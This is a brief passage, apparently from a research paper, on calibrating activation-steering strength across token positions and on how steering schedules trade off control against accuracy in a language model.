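Steering 128 positions at a strength of 0.1 corresponds to steering one position at 12.8 if all of them receive equal attention, but at only 0.4 if that one position receives a quarter of the total attention. In the measurements, the predicted strength gave the closest match of the strengths tested. But matching the effect exactly may also cause the same loss of accuracy, so the strengths for the main experiments were chosen by testing control and accuracy together.

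Letting the steering strength fade over the course of an answer or adjust to the activations gave stronger control than brief steering in several tests, but none of these schedules consistently improved both control and accuracy.
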